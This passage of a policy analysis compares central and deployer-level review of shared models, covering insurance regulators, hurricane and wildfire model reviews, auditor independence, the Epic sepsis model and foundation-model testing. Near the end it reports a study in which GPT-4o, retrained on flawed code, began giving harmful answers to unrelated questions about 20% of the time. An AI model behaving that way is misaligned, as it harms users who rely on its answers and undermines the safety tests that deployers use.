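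TruSight was an American attempt to do this as a business. American Express, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo founded it in 2017 to assess the companies that supply banks. If twenty banks each assess the same fifty suppliers, they carry out a thousand assessments, which a shared company could replace with fifty. TruSight collected and checked each supplier's answers to a standard set of questions, along with supporting evidence, and provided a report, which was not public, to the banks that paid for it.

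A bank could use a TruSight report in its own review but still had to make the decision itself. The US banking agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships likewise allows banks to share assessments but holds each bank responsible for managing its own risks. In January 2023 S&P Global, the financial data company, bought TruSight and combined it with its own vendor-assessment business. S&P continued to sell shared assessments, so the sale does not mean that pooling had failed. But the banks had set out to own their central reviewer, and after the sale they were only customers of one.

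### An insurance model and a foundation model compared

The cloud schemes work partly because a security control, such as encrypting stored data, means much the same thing to every customer. This is only partly true of insurance models and much less true of foundation models.

| | Home-insurance pricing model | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Estimating losses on houses | Many unrelated tasks |
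| Outcome data | Claims, which insurers already record | Scattered among deployers, and often never collected |
| Version changes | Occasional, and often subject to a new filing | Frequent, and often at the provider's discretion |
| Reviewer's access | The regulator can demand supporting information | Mostly by agreement with the developer |
| Legal power to refuse | States can disapprove rates and filings | No routine US power; the EU can restrict a model after release |

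The twenty insurers in the earlier example may disagree about how to use their model's estimate, but they would agree on whether it was wrong. Deployers of a foundation model might disagree about whether an output was wrong at all. Leaving out a detail could be dangerous in a hospital's summary of medical notes but helpful in a luggage company's answer about a lost suitcase. A central reviewer could make its job more like an insurance analyst's by testing a single use, such as medical summaries, but then the luggage company would get little for its share of the cost.

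An insurer has to pay claims, so it records them whether or not anybody plans to check a model against them. Foundation models have no such automatic record of outcomes. If one leaves an allergy out of a medical summary, the doctor may never notice, and a doctor who does notice may tell only the hospital. The EU's duty to report serious incidents should catch some of the worst cases but not the small, frequent errors that determine whether a tool is worth using. Some uses are easier to check. Developers can run tests on software that a model writes, and an insurer that used a foundation model to judge roofs from photographs could compare the model's judgments with later claims.

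Frequent updates are a problem even for a reviewer with good data. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so a review of a foundation model could be out of date before Iowa's waiting period for a filing ended. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) reported that frontier systems were also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A provider can help by keeping a tested version available under a fixed name, so deployers know which model the findings describe. But the software around the model and the way people use it will keep changing. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine periodic audits with automatic monitoring, and withdraw a finding once its assumptions no longer held.

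AI testers can examine a product more directly than insurance regulators can, but they have less power to require access. CAISI's testers could run an unreleased model with its safeguards off, but only because the developer had agreed to provide it. A developer that objects to the testers' questions can leave a voluntary program. Iowa's insurance commissioner may see only documents, but the waiting period for a new rate doesn't begin until the insurer has supplied any missing information, so an insurer that withholds it cannot use the rate.

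The US government can stop a foundation model in an emergency but has no regular procedure for doing so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, according to the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). The department lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. Companies that had built products on those models had no filing to consult and no deadline to plan around. Amodei's proposal would give the government a standing power to block models under a defined administrative process, and the European Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model since August 2026. Both powers apply to the whole model, whereas an insurance regulator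 can reject an insurer's use of a model to price home insurance in one state while the hospital and the luggage company keep using it.

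## Three views on who should review a shared model

In February 2026, insurers, vendors, regulators and consumer advocates commented on the NAIC's December draft and took three positions on who should review a shared model. Some wanted a central review that every insurer could rely on. The insurers' trade associations mostly wanted each insurer to keep judging the models it uses. Consumer advocates wanted regulators to supervise the vendors directly. The groups overlapped, and commenters who agreed on a fact sometimes drew opposite conclusions from it. The debate on foundation models is split in the same way.

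### Review once and let everyone rely on it

The case for a single review starts with cost. The $75,000 a year that Thompson's typical insurer paid for ISO's general liability products came to 15 cents per $100 of premium. The $11 million or more that ISO spent on them in 2005 did not include its earlier spending on computers and expertise. Thompson compared these sums with the insurer's profit. In 2004, the best of the five years he considered, insurers earned 9.1% of premium, which would have given this one about $4.6 million on its $50 million of premium. Paying for even half of ISO's work would have wiped that out. In an average year, it would have taken less. (Thompson put the average year's profit at nearly $4.4 million, but he also said that the average margin was only a little over half of 2004's, which would make it about $2.4 million.)

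Lawrence Sullivan, an antitrust scholar whom ISO retained for a California proceeding in 1996, considered whether insurers could pool their data but each do their own analysis. In a reply that Thompson quotes, he argued that if ISO supplied only several years of losses from every state, sorted by class of business, each insurer would have to build a system to work out the trends. This would cost far more than the insurer saved in payments to ISO. Sullivan expected some small insurers to withdraw or never enter the market. In return, the market would get a wider range of predictions, perhaps less expert ones, which he did not think was worth it. The same reasoning applies to AI deployers who share a set of test questions but must each run the tests and interpret the results.

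Expertise is also scarce. ISO had more than 150 actuaries in 2006, and twenty insurers could hardly each hire as many. The National Alliance of Life Companies, which represents smaller life and health insurers, told the NAIC that its members typically lack the people and money to develop AI products themselves. The alliance opposed the draft, but its description supports the case for central review, since an insurer that cannot build a model will probably struggle to review one. Regulators have limited staff too. Maryland's insurance department asked whether it would have to analyze the same model twice, once when the vendor filed it and again when an insurer did, and warned that two full reviews could become unwieldy.

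Supporters also argue that a shared review would help small companies most. At the NAIC's February meeting, J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council, which represents insurance technology firms, said that a consistent national process would suit smaller insurers better than fifty separate ones. Doug Ommen, the Iowa commissioner, replied that the industry was starting to see the promise of outside models, and that he hoped opening the registration process to all companies would put those models within small insurers' reach. A large insurer can pay its own data scientists to satisfy the regulator, but a small one may have to rely on somebody else's review or do without the model. Thompson had made a similar claim for loss costs, adding that they help large insurers enter states where they have little business.

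Central review saves little unless insurers can rely on the result. The Committee of Annuity Insurers, whose 33 members write about 80% of the country's annuity business, made this point most directly. It argued that if regulators are going to evaluate vendors and their models, insurers should be able to use the approval in their own vendor management and spend less on checking. The committee suggested a clearinghouse like the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact, a joint body of 46 states that has issued close to 100 uniform product standards. An expert staff would review each vendor, and every member state would recognize the result. The committee also wanted written review methods, prepared with help from technical experts. It asked for a neutral appeals process as well, because a wrong refusal would shut a vendor out of all the member states at once.

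Other supporters would leave the states more control. ZestyAI, a vendor that holds rating-organization or equivalent licenses in nearly every state, proposed one standard package of documents for each model, which several states could rely on while each remained free to ask for more. ZestyAI has already paid for the kind of governance it recommends, so such a standard would presumably suit it better than a less prepared rival. ISO focused on the paperwork, estimating that there would be more than 43,000 separate registrations if each of the roughly 800 young technology firms at a 2025 insurance conference sold in all 54 jurisdictions. Many of those firms will never sell that widely, but even a tenth as many registrations would involve a lot of repetition. In cloud security, federal agencies can already rely on existing assessments in the way the annuity insurers want, because under FedRAMP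 they presume those assessments are adequate.

### Leave the review to each deployer

Some would leave review with the deployer because the deployer is already responsible for the result. ACLI agreed with the draft that insurers are responsible, and concluded that compulsory vendor registration was therefore unnecessary. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) counted 25 jurisdictions that had adopted the NAIC's model bulletin on AI, which already warns insurers that examiners may ask how they have audited their AI vendors. One regulator, New Hampshire's chief property and casualty actuary Christian Citarella, also favored this approach. He was confident that his department could review vendors' models through the insurers that use them, and he worried that registering vendors might make insurers seem less responsible for their own products.

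The deployer also knows how it uses the model, and the provider may not. Microsoft gave the fullest version of this argument. Its Azure Foundry service offers more than 11,000 AI models, and customers can use them without telling Microsoft why. An insurer may not even be Microsoft's customer, because it may have bought software from another company that built the model into its product. Whether the finished system treats applicants fairly depends on the insurer's data, its cutoffs for accepting people and the employees who check the decisions. Microsoft therefore wanted deployers to assess the impact, test for bias and monitor the results, and providers to supply safeguards, documents and testing tools. Microsoft had a stake in the outcome, because it asked the NAIC to exclude general-purpose providers, including itself. Still, it cannot know the cutoffs that an insurer sets for refusing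 customers.

Under this division of work, deployers need enough information from providers, and the commenters suggested several ways for them to get it. Microsoft said it already accepts audits by its financial customers and examinations by their regulators, and that the NAIC could require insurers to put such terms in their contracts. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wanted developers to make standard disclosures, perhaps as "model cards", short documents that describe a model in a fixed format. NAMIC pointed to states that let unlicensed vendors file models directly through SERFF. If those filings give regulators what they need, other states could copy the practice without creating a registry.

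Insurers' associations argued that outside review would also cost more than it was worth. AHIP said that health plans were already testing their AI systems, so having outsiders review all of them would be enormously expensive and duplicate the plans' own work. If regulators insisted on outside review, AHIP wanted them to limit it to high-risk clinical uses that could directly harm patients.

AHIP also asked the NAIC to exempt general-purpose providers of foundation models if it kept a broad definition of "third party", naming OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples. AHIP said these providers would probably not want to submit to the framework, and health plans would then lose access to widely used technology. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association likewise predicted that vendors with the most advanced models would be unlikely to register under rules for a single industry.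 AHIP's argument rests on the providers' bargaining power, so it would apply even if their models needed more scrutiny than an insurance specialist's. Microsoft's argument, that a general-purpose provider does not know what its customers are doing, does not depend on whether providers are willing to register.

The NAIC is developing a tool that fits this view. Its AI Systems Evaluation Tool is a common set of questions that state examiners put to one insurer at a time. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that twelve states joined the pilot: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some added the questions to examinations already scheduled, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Examiners ask about matters such as an AI system's purpose and the data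 behind it. By August the working group had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to clarify its purpose. It does not certify or rate anything, and it creates no new law. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC broadened the pilot in September. The plan was to revise the questions twice and consider adopting a final version at the fall meeting.

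Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, recommended the tool to the NAIC as a practical alternative to reviewing large numbers of model filings. If examiners used it on the twenty insurers that share a home-insurance model, they could learn how each insurer had set the model up, who oversaw it and whether anyone had checked it against local claims. They would also ask the same questions about training data of all twenty insurers, who would presumably all have to get their answers from the same vendor.

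### Have public authorities supervise the provider

Supporters of direct supervision are concerned that regulators cannot get the information they need about models. NAMIC, which doubted that this problem called for a new framework, summarized the working group's account of it. When a state asks an insurer about a pricing model, the insurer does not have the information. The state then asks the vendor, which refuses because the information is a trade secret. The insurer remains legally responsible, but the state cannot tell whether the model is fair. At the NAIC's February meeting, Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute said that when consumers complain, regulators reply that they have no legislative mandate to investigate how insurers arrived at their claims payments. She considered it imperative that regulators have the right to examine vendors' software and the architecture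 of their models.

Like Microsoft, twenty-five consumer representatives to the NAIC observed in a joint letter that a vendor may not know everything its customers do with its product. They added that the insurer may not know either when it signs the contract. Microsoft concluded that general-purpose providers should be left out, but the consumer representatives wanted every data or model vendor doing business with a state-regulated insurer to register, whatever the product was for. States would then review only the uses that directly affect consumers. Vendors and insurers would not have to decide in advance whether a use was covered, and a regulator who later became worried would already know whom to contact.

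One of the signers, Eric Ellsworth of the nonprofit Consumers' Checkbook, gave an example at the February meeting. An insurer might buy poor-quality data from a large online vendor for marketing or another seemingly harmless purpose, and the data could lead to serious problems that no one understands. A rule that covered only pricing and underwriting would miss this case.

The consumer representatives also thought that registration would impose little burden. They compared the form to the ones companies already fill out when they take on a new client, and proposed a single national database maintained by the NAIC. A vendor would register once under one identifier, and states could easily share what they had learned about it. The letter opposed any exemption for small vendors, arguing that early regulation leads companies to adopt good design and governance sooner. Peter Kochenburger, another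 consumer advocate, questioned the claim that the framework would stifle innovation. He told the meeting that insurers had to ensure their innovations were beneficial, and that regulators should be able to protect consumers as well as they had before.

A vendor with duties of its own may also keep regulators better informed. Sam Kloese, an NAIC actuary who works with the team that reviews rating models for the states, described how companies handle model updates that use new data but keep the same variables. Insurers, which the states regulate directly, generally file all of these updates, but the team has found that some vendors are unsure whether they have to. Kloese gave no count. A clearer rule might fix the problem without broader supervision.

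Deployers may also lack the independence to review a shared model. Everson recalled a proposed merger of auto claims vendors around 2003, which the Federal Trade Commission investigated. By her account, one of the companies said that insurers had great economic power over it, required it to develop special software for them, and contributed $500,000 to $600,000 to the work. An insurer that has paid for a product built to its own specifications is unlikely to find fault with it on a customer's behalf. With foundation models, the deployer is usually the weaker party, but faults may still go uncorrected. A small insurer that depends on OpenAI or Google may see a fault and be unable to get it fixed, whereas a public authority would at least have a chance.

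Advocates of public oversight of foundation models add that some of the harm falls on outsiders. If a model helps a criminal attack a power company, the victims may have no connection with any deployer. A hospital that uses the model to summarize notes has little reason to test for that danger, and it usually could not do so because it cannot switch off the model's safeguards. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing addresses risks of this kind, and the EU's AI Office can already evaluate models itself.

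Microsoft objected that no financial regulator anywhere supervises technology companies the way the NAIC draft proposed. That is largely right about the scale, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets European financial supervisors directly oversee and inspect technology suppliers they designate as critical. They oversee a short list of companies and do not register every model vendor.

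For a while, American insurance regulators seemed likely to go further. Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that in March the working group still expected to require vendors to register, so that regulators could identify them and hold them to minimum governance standards, but did not intend to license them fully. By July, as described earlier, registration had become voluntary. Even the consumer representatives, who wanted regulators to supervise providers, would have kept insurers responsible for testing a model on their own business.

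### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about where most faults arise. One good review can find faults in the model for every insurer, but even a good central review will miss faults that come from the way each insurer uses the model. The commenters mostly offered examples, which cannot show how common each kind of fault is.

They also disagree about what a deployer can find out on its own. Microsoft's contractual audits may work well for a national insurer. The National Alliance of Life Companies said smaller insurers have limited leverage over vendors' terms, which suggests a right to audit could be hard for them to get and expensive to use. But ACLI feared that the same lack of leverage would prevent small insurers from persuading their vendors to register, and that compulsory registration would leave them with fewer models to choose from.

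It is also unclear whether providers would leave, since the evidence so far is mostly predictions by insurers' associations and their members. ZestyAI has accepted licensing in nearly every state, but a company that specializes in insurance has much more reason to do so than OpenAI or Google. People also disagree about whether the variation in predictions that Sullivan was willing to give up is wasteful or prevents one reviewer's mistake from reaching every insurer.

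The first legal question is what authority states have over vendors. New Hampshire thought that registration would probably require new legislation or rules. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data vendor, said that several states interpret their laws as barring vendors from filing with the insurance department or sharing documents with it directly. Virginia does not accept filings from vendors as such, but a vendor can file its own model if it becomes a licensed rate service organization. Missouri's actuary was not sure that any state law would let the department keep a vendor's information confidential, and confidentiality could matter as much to the vendor as registration.

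The commenters were also unsure what effect an approval would have. The annuity insurers wanted to rely on it. AHIP preferred internal review but suggested letting insurers use vendors on an approved list without further checks. It also asked whether an approved vendor would itself become responsible for complying with insurance law. The December draft left insurers responsible for everything. Insurers or other deployers that organized a review themselves would also need to know how much competitors may lawfully tell one another about a model that helps set their prices.

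## Whether a central review finds the faults that matter

Insurers can sensibly rely on a central review only if it finds most of the serious faults in a model. American insurance regulators already review some models centrally. The NAIC runs a small team that reviews pricing models for the states, a Florida commission decides which hurricane models insurers can use in their rates, and California began reviewing wildfire models in 2025. Faults that reviewers miss usually leave no record, so the evidence is mostly about what each body examines and what happens to its findings.

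### The NAIC's model review team

In April 2018 the NAIC's Executive Committee told its managers to research the skills and staff they would need to help states coordinate reviews of predictive models. Reviews began to take shape in 2019, and in June 2025 the NAIC (2025) published a draft manual of its review team's procedures. A state that has signed an agreement with the NAIC can request a free review of a rate model. The state's analyst first searches a confidential database for an earlier review of the same model. If there is none, the analyst collects the insurer's documents and sends them to the team, which writes a technical report. The analyst decides what to ask the insurer, and the team can help assess the answers. The report goes into the database, where regulators in other participating states can read it.

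The team is too small to review everything. Its manual limits reviews to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors licensed or operating in at least ten states, with occasional exceptions for new products and innovative methods. The vendor in the earlier example, whose customers sell in ten states, would barely qualify. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected that size is a poor guide to risk, because a large insurer can hire skilled modelers and adapt a vendor's model to its own business. It suggested also considering complaints and the quality of each insurer's governance. This criticism is fair for insurers, but reach seems a better guide for vendors, because a fault in a widely used model affects more people and more states can use the report.

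The team's review does not cover some serious faults. The team does not separately test whether a model's results correlate with characteristics that the law forbids insurers to use, and it does not test for *disparate impact*, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. A hail model that used fine geographic detail could therefore get a good technical report and still lead insurers to overcharge a minority neighborhood. The team also does not recommend whether to accept or reject a model. The NAIC supplies its reports without any warranty, and a state that signs the agreement gives up any claim for losses from relying on them.

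The NAIC's actuarial task force adopted the manual on November 4, 2025, with one abstention, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025). A drafting group had revised the manual after comments, but the tracked changes attached to the minutes affect only the checklists of documents that states must collect, so the limits on the team's work appear unchanged.

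In December 2025 the task force's chair, Christian Citarella, corrected a consulting firm that had told a webinar audience that the team had accepted its model. According to the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2026), Citarella said that the team does not accept, approve or endorse models, and that two regulators can read the same report and reach different decisions under their own laws. The NAIC repeated the point in its summary of the meeting and described the reports as working papers. Vendors have an incentive to present a review as an approval, because customers would pay more for an approved model.

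Larry Steinert, an Indiana regulator, asked at the same meeting whether the team tells regulators when it finds a fundamental flaw. Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC answered that the team documents all issues in its report, which it posts to the database. Participating states also get a monthly email listing new reports. But if Iowa approves a model in March and the team finds a serious flaw in it in June while working for Ohio, somebody in Iowa has to notice the new report, connect it with the earlier filing and reconsider the approval.

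Insurers would be even less likely to learn about the flaw, because only regulators can read the reports. Allstate asked for copies to improve its later filings. NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, made a similar request and said its members generally found the team slower than the states' own reviewers. A copy could be quite useful to an insurer that uses a vendor's model, since the vendor may be the only other party who could tell it about the flaw.

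### Florida's hurricane models

Florida's commission has more power over the models it reviews. An insurer cannot estimate hurricane losses well from its own claims, because a town may go decades without a major storm. A hurricane model instead simulates thousands of possible storms, estimates the wind at each house and the resulting damage, and applies the terms of the policy. Experts can disagree about every step. The Florida Legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, partly to resolve such conflicts among actuaries.

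The commission publishes standards, and vendors submit documents to show that their models meet them. In 2005 a model from the vendor RMS passed all 35 standards then in force, which covered weather, damage to buildings, actuarial methods, statistics and computing, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Hurricane Model Gains Recertification from Fla. Commission* (2005). A team of outside experts also examines each model on site. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk's model describes a four-day visit in March 2025 and another day in April. The Verisk staff present included engineers and an information-security manager, so the experts could question people who worked on the model.

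The commission then votes on whether the model is acceptable. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) provides for closed sessions, public sessions and appeals. It also sets out when an acceptance expires and what happens if someone discovers differences in a model after its acceptance. The commission accepted Moody's latest hurricane model on June 12, 2025, which allowed insurers to use it in residential rate filings (Mixides, 2025, *Moody’s releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*).

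Established vendors usually pass. Cotality (2025) announced that its model had won its twentieth consecutive acceptance since 1997. A record like that could mean that the vendor builds good models, corrects faults during the review, or faces standards that are easy to meet. The number of passes alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, particularly since a vendor is unlikely to submit a model it expects to fail.

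Two insurers can use models that have passed every standard and still get rather different answers. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, Verisk estimated insured losses at $42 billion to $57 billion, RMS at $53 billion to $74 billion, and Karen Clark & Company at about $63 billion. The commission had accepted hurricane models from all three firms. Their estimates did not cover exactly the same losses and also involved judgments made after the storm hit, but the top of RMS's range was still about 75% higher than the bottom of Verisk's.

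Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke Jr. made a broader criticism in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017). They argued that nobody can measure Florida's hurricane risk precisely, and that modelers choose among conflicting scientific theories partly according to the outcomes they prefer. If they are right, the commission can check that a model is competent but can't establish that its risk estimate is correct. The criticism is strongest for the rarest storms, which have the least data. It is weaker for errors in code or building records, because experts can find those whatever theory they favor.

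The standards can still stop a contested assumption from reaching customers directly. In 2006 RMS introduced a five-year outlook that assumed more frequent storms and raised expected losses in Florida and nearby states by about 40%. The version that Florida accepted for setting rates used the long-term record instead. No hurricane made landfall in Florida from 2006 through 2015. Rates based on the higher forecast would have cost homeowners a good deal during those years, although the lack of landfalls does not prove that the long-term record was the better guide. Some homeowners may have paid for the higher forecast anyway, because reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) could use the new outlook to set their own prices.

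Florida can also check vendors' models against a public hurricane model, rather than relying only on the vendors' own documents. The state funds this model at Florida International University, and it goes through the same review. The experts spent three days on it in May 2025, according to their *Professional Team Report* (2025). Under the Florida Legislature's *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, the insurance regulator can use the public model when reviewing rate filings, and insurers can get access to it too. If a vendor's model predicts $400 of annual losses for a house and the public model predicts $200, the regulator doesn't know which one is wrong but does know to ask why they differ.

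Small updates get a lighter review. In June 2025 Moody's asked the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to accept a new version of the software platform that runs its model. According to the commission's letter, its acting chair consulted two of the outside experts and agreed that the update appeared functionally equivalent to the accepted version. A full review of every update would be slow, and this one was only meant to change how customers run the model. But a lighter review depends on the vendor correctly identifying which changes could affect the results.

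### California's wildfire models

Until recently, California was the only state that did not let insurers base rates on forward-looking catastrophe models, according to LAist. A December 2024 regulation now allows them and lets a vendor submit a wildfire model to the insurance department's Model Advisor before any insurer uses it in a rate application. The department calls this procedure a pre-application required information determination, because it ends with a list of the information about the model that insurers must file.

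Verisk submitted the first model on January 2, 2025, and the Model Advisor, Kara Voss, finished reviewing it in July. The California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025) describes 13 meetings with Verisk and outside participants about how the model simulates fires, estimates damage and calculates insured losses. Voss also supplied data and instructions for test cases that varied the fuel around a building, the features of the building and its lot, and the policy terms. The department concluded that the results were consistent with Verisk's stated method and validation results, and that the model met the department's standards. The determination lasts four years unless Verisk makes a substantive change.

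These test cases are good at finding models that respond in the wrong direction, for instance by predicting lower losses when there is more brush near a house, but less good at finding models whose predictions are too high everywhere. Suppose wildfire losses in an area average $200 per house per year, and a model predicts $400. The model could still respond sensibly to every change in brush, roofs and deductibles. To find the error, a reviewer would need to compare the predictions with real losses, which is hard because severe wildfires are rare in any one place.

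The California Department of Insurance's *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the department had also finished reviewing models from Karen Clark & Company and Moody's, and had made all three reviewed models available to every insurer. A fourth vendor, Cotality, petitioned for a review in November, according to the department's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure*. The outside participants in that review were an insurance services firm and a neighborhood fire-safety group.

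Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that took part in the Verisk review, has been the main critic. It complained in *Broken Promise* that the department had reviewed the models in private and that vendors did not have to give regulators or the public access to them. It also argued that the vendors had conflicts of interest. Berkshire Hathaway, which owns the insurer GEICO, is Moody's largest shareholder and could gain if a model pushed rates too high. This ownership is a reason to check the model carefully, but it is not evidence that the model's predictions are wrong.

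Confidentiality was the most contentious issue. Participants had to submit a nondisclosure agreement or a proposed protective order, according to a letter from Voss (2025). Consumer Watchdog argued that such agreements would stop independent groups from testing a model's accuracy and publishing the results. The department answered that the process was open to anyone who applied. Voss pointed out in the California Department of Insurance's *Consumer Watchdog’s Petition to Participate and Notice of Intent to Seek Compensation* (2025) that the state had posted Verisk's petition the day it arrived and that Consumer Watchdog's own application had succeeded. The required information about a model also becomes public once an insurer files a rate application that relies on the model.

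Outsiders could attend the meetings and raise questions, which is more than they can do in the NAIC's reviews. But an expert can test much less by attending a demonstration than by running the model on thousands of houses, and the department's notice describes documents, demonstrations and test results but no independent runs by participants. Participants also had to work for months without knowing whether anyone would pay them, because consumer groups could request compensation only after the state had resolved a rate application that used the model. That would discourage the kind of expert who might find an obscure fault.

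Consumer Watchdog has also tried to judge the rules by their results. *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes* (Balber, 2026) reports that by September 2026 ten insurers had sought $571 million in increases while promising only about 12,000 new policies. The group divided the increases by the number of new policies and got about $47,000 per policy. But existing customers would pay the increases too, so this figure is not the cost of a new policy. Rates could also rise either because a model exaggerates wildfire risk or because the old rates were too low. Telling which is true would require a better check of the model's predictions.

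California may eventually have a public wildfire model. In October 2025 the governor signed a law that has the state's universities and the insurance department build one, according to The Auto Channel's *California to Create First Public Wildfire Catastrophe Model* (2025). Outsiders could then compare its estimates with a vendor's, much as Florida's regulator already can for hurricanes.

### Who should choose and pay the reviewer

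The best evidence on this question comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures emissions on three visits and reports to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees. For most plants, this was less than a proper audit would have cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

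Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the regulator. In two industrial regions, they studied all 473 plants that had to hire private auditors. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 in the old one, according to the University of Chicago Urban Labs. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fee fixed in advance that covered the measurements plus a modest profit. Independent technicians then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

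Technicians who checked a sample of plants under the old system found that 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Under the new system, that share fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come merely from hiring more honest people. Average pollution at plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

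The experiment is a strong argument against letting a model's provider choose and pay its own reviewer. It cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together, although they found some nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. There is therefore little reason to expect the same result from copying only the central pool. With a fixed fee and no back-checks, a reviewer might do careless work and still be paid.

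Some back-checks would also be harder for model reviewers, because two experts could reasonably disagree about the chance of a severe hurricane, while two technicians measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. But a second team could repeat many of the tests that make up much of a review. It could rerun a fifth of the accuracy tests on the twenty insurers' pricing model, or check a sample of the medical summaries that the first team had judged error-free.

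Who pays into the pool also matters. If the twenty insurers paid for the review together, the vendor could no longer fire a critical reviewer, but the insurers might still prefer a reviewer who approved models that let them charge more. In Gujarat, neither the plants nor the auditors controlled the assignments or the back-checks. A pool for AI models would need similar independence from both the provider and the deployers. Florida and California have part of this independence, since vendors there don't choose who reviews their models.

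### The Epic sepsis model

Even an honest and competent central review can produce results that don't hold for a particular deployer. Hospitals learned this from a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, offered the model to its customers, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's record and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

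Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This common measure of accuracy is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63.

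The model did worse in practice than one might expect from that number. At the threshold the researchers examined, it produced alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Staff would have had to look into nearly 7,000 cases to find about 840 with sepsis, or about one in eight, while some 1,700 patients with sepsis had no alert.

Part of the problem was in the product. Epic's definition of sepsis relied on billing records, and the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point may look accurate without being much help. A central reviewer with medical expertise could have found these problems once, on behalf of all the hospitals, by using a standard clinical definition and counting only the alerts that came before treatment.

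Other differences came from the hospitals. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network and found scores ranging from 0.55 to 0.73. It generally did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses. A central review could have measured this range and warned hospitals about it. But a hospital could not have learned from the range alone whether its own result was close to guessing or reasonably good.

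Epic disputed the Michigan results at first, arguing that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it released a redesigned version that used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. That should improve accuracy, but each hospital would then have its own version to test.

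### How results change when deployers use foundation models

Foundation models give deployers many more ways to change the results. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the following studies, so the scores are out of date. The comparisons are still useful because each study changed something a deployer might change.

One such change is the wording of a request. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues put difficult science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o many times, sometimes politely and sometimes as a command. The wording changed the average score little but greatly changed accuracy on particular questions. A central reviewer who published only the average could correctly report that politeness hardly mattered, even though it could matter quite a lot to a deployer whose product sends the model the same few kinds of question every day.

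A model's score can also depend on the software around it and the language of the test. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in December 2025 that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on a test of repairing computer programs varied by up to 11 percentage points, depending on the software that let it read files and run commands. Weihao Xuan and colleagues (2025) built a test called MMLU-ProX, which asks identical questions in 29 languages, and found gaps of up to 24 points between languages, so a hospital that serves many Swahili speakers would learn little from an English score.

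Retraining can have effects that nobody would think to test for. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The retrained model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. Few deployers would deliberately train a model on flawed code, but the experiment shows why a deployer that retrains a model should repeat the general safety tests as well as testing the new skill.

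How people use a model can matter more than any of these changes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description directly. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. Users often left out important details and did not always recognize the right suggestion. Newer models may ask better questions, but a test without users still couldn't show whether patients benefit.

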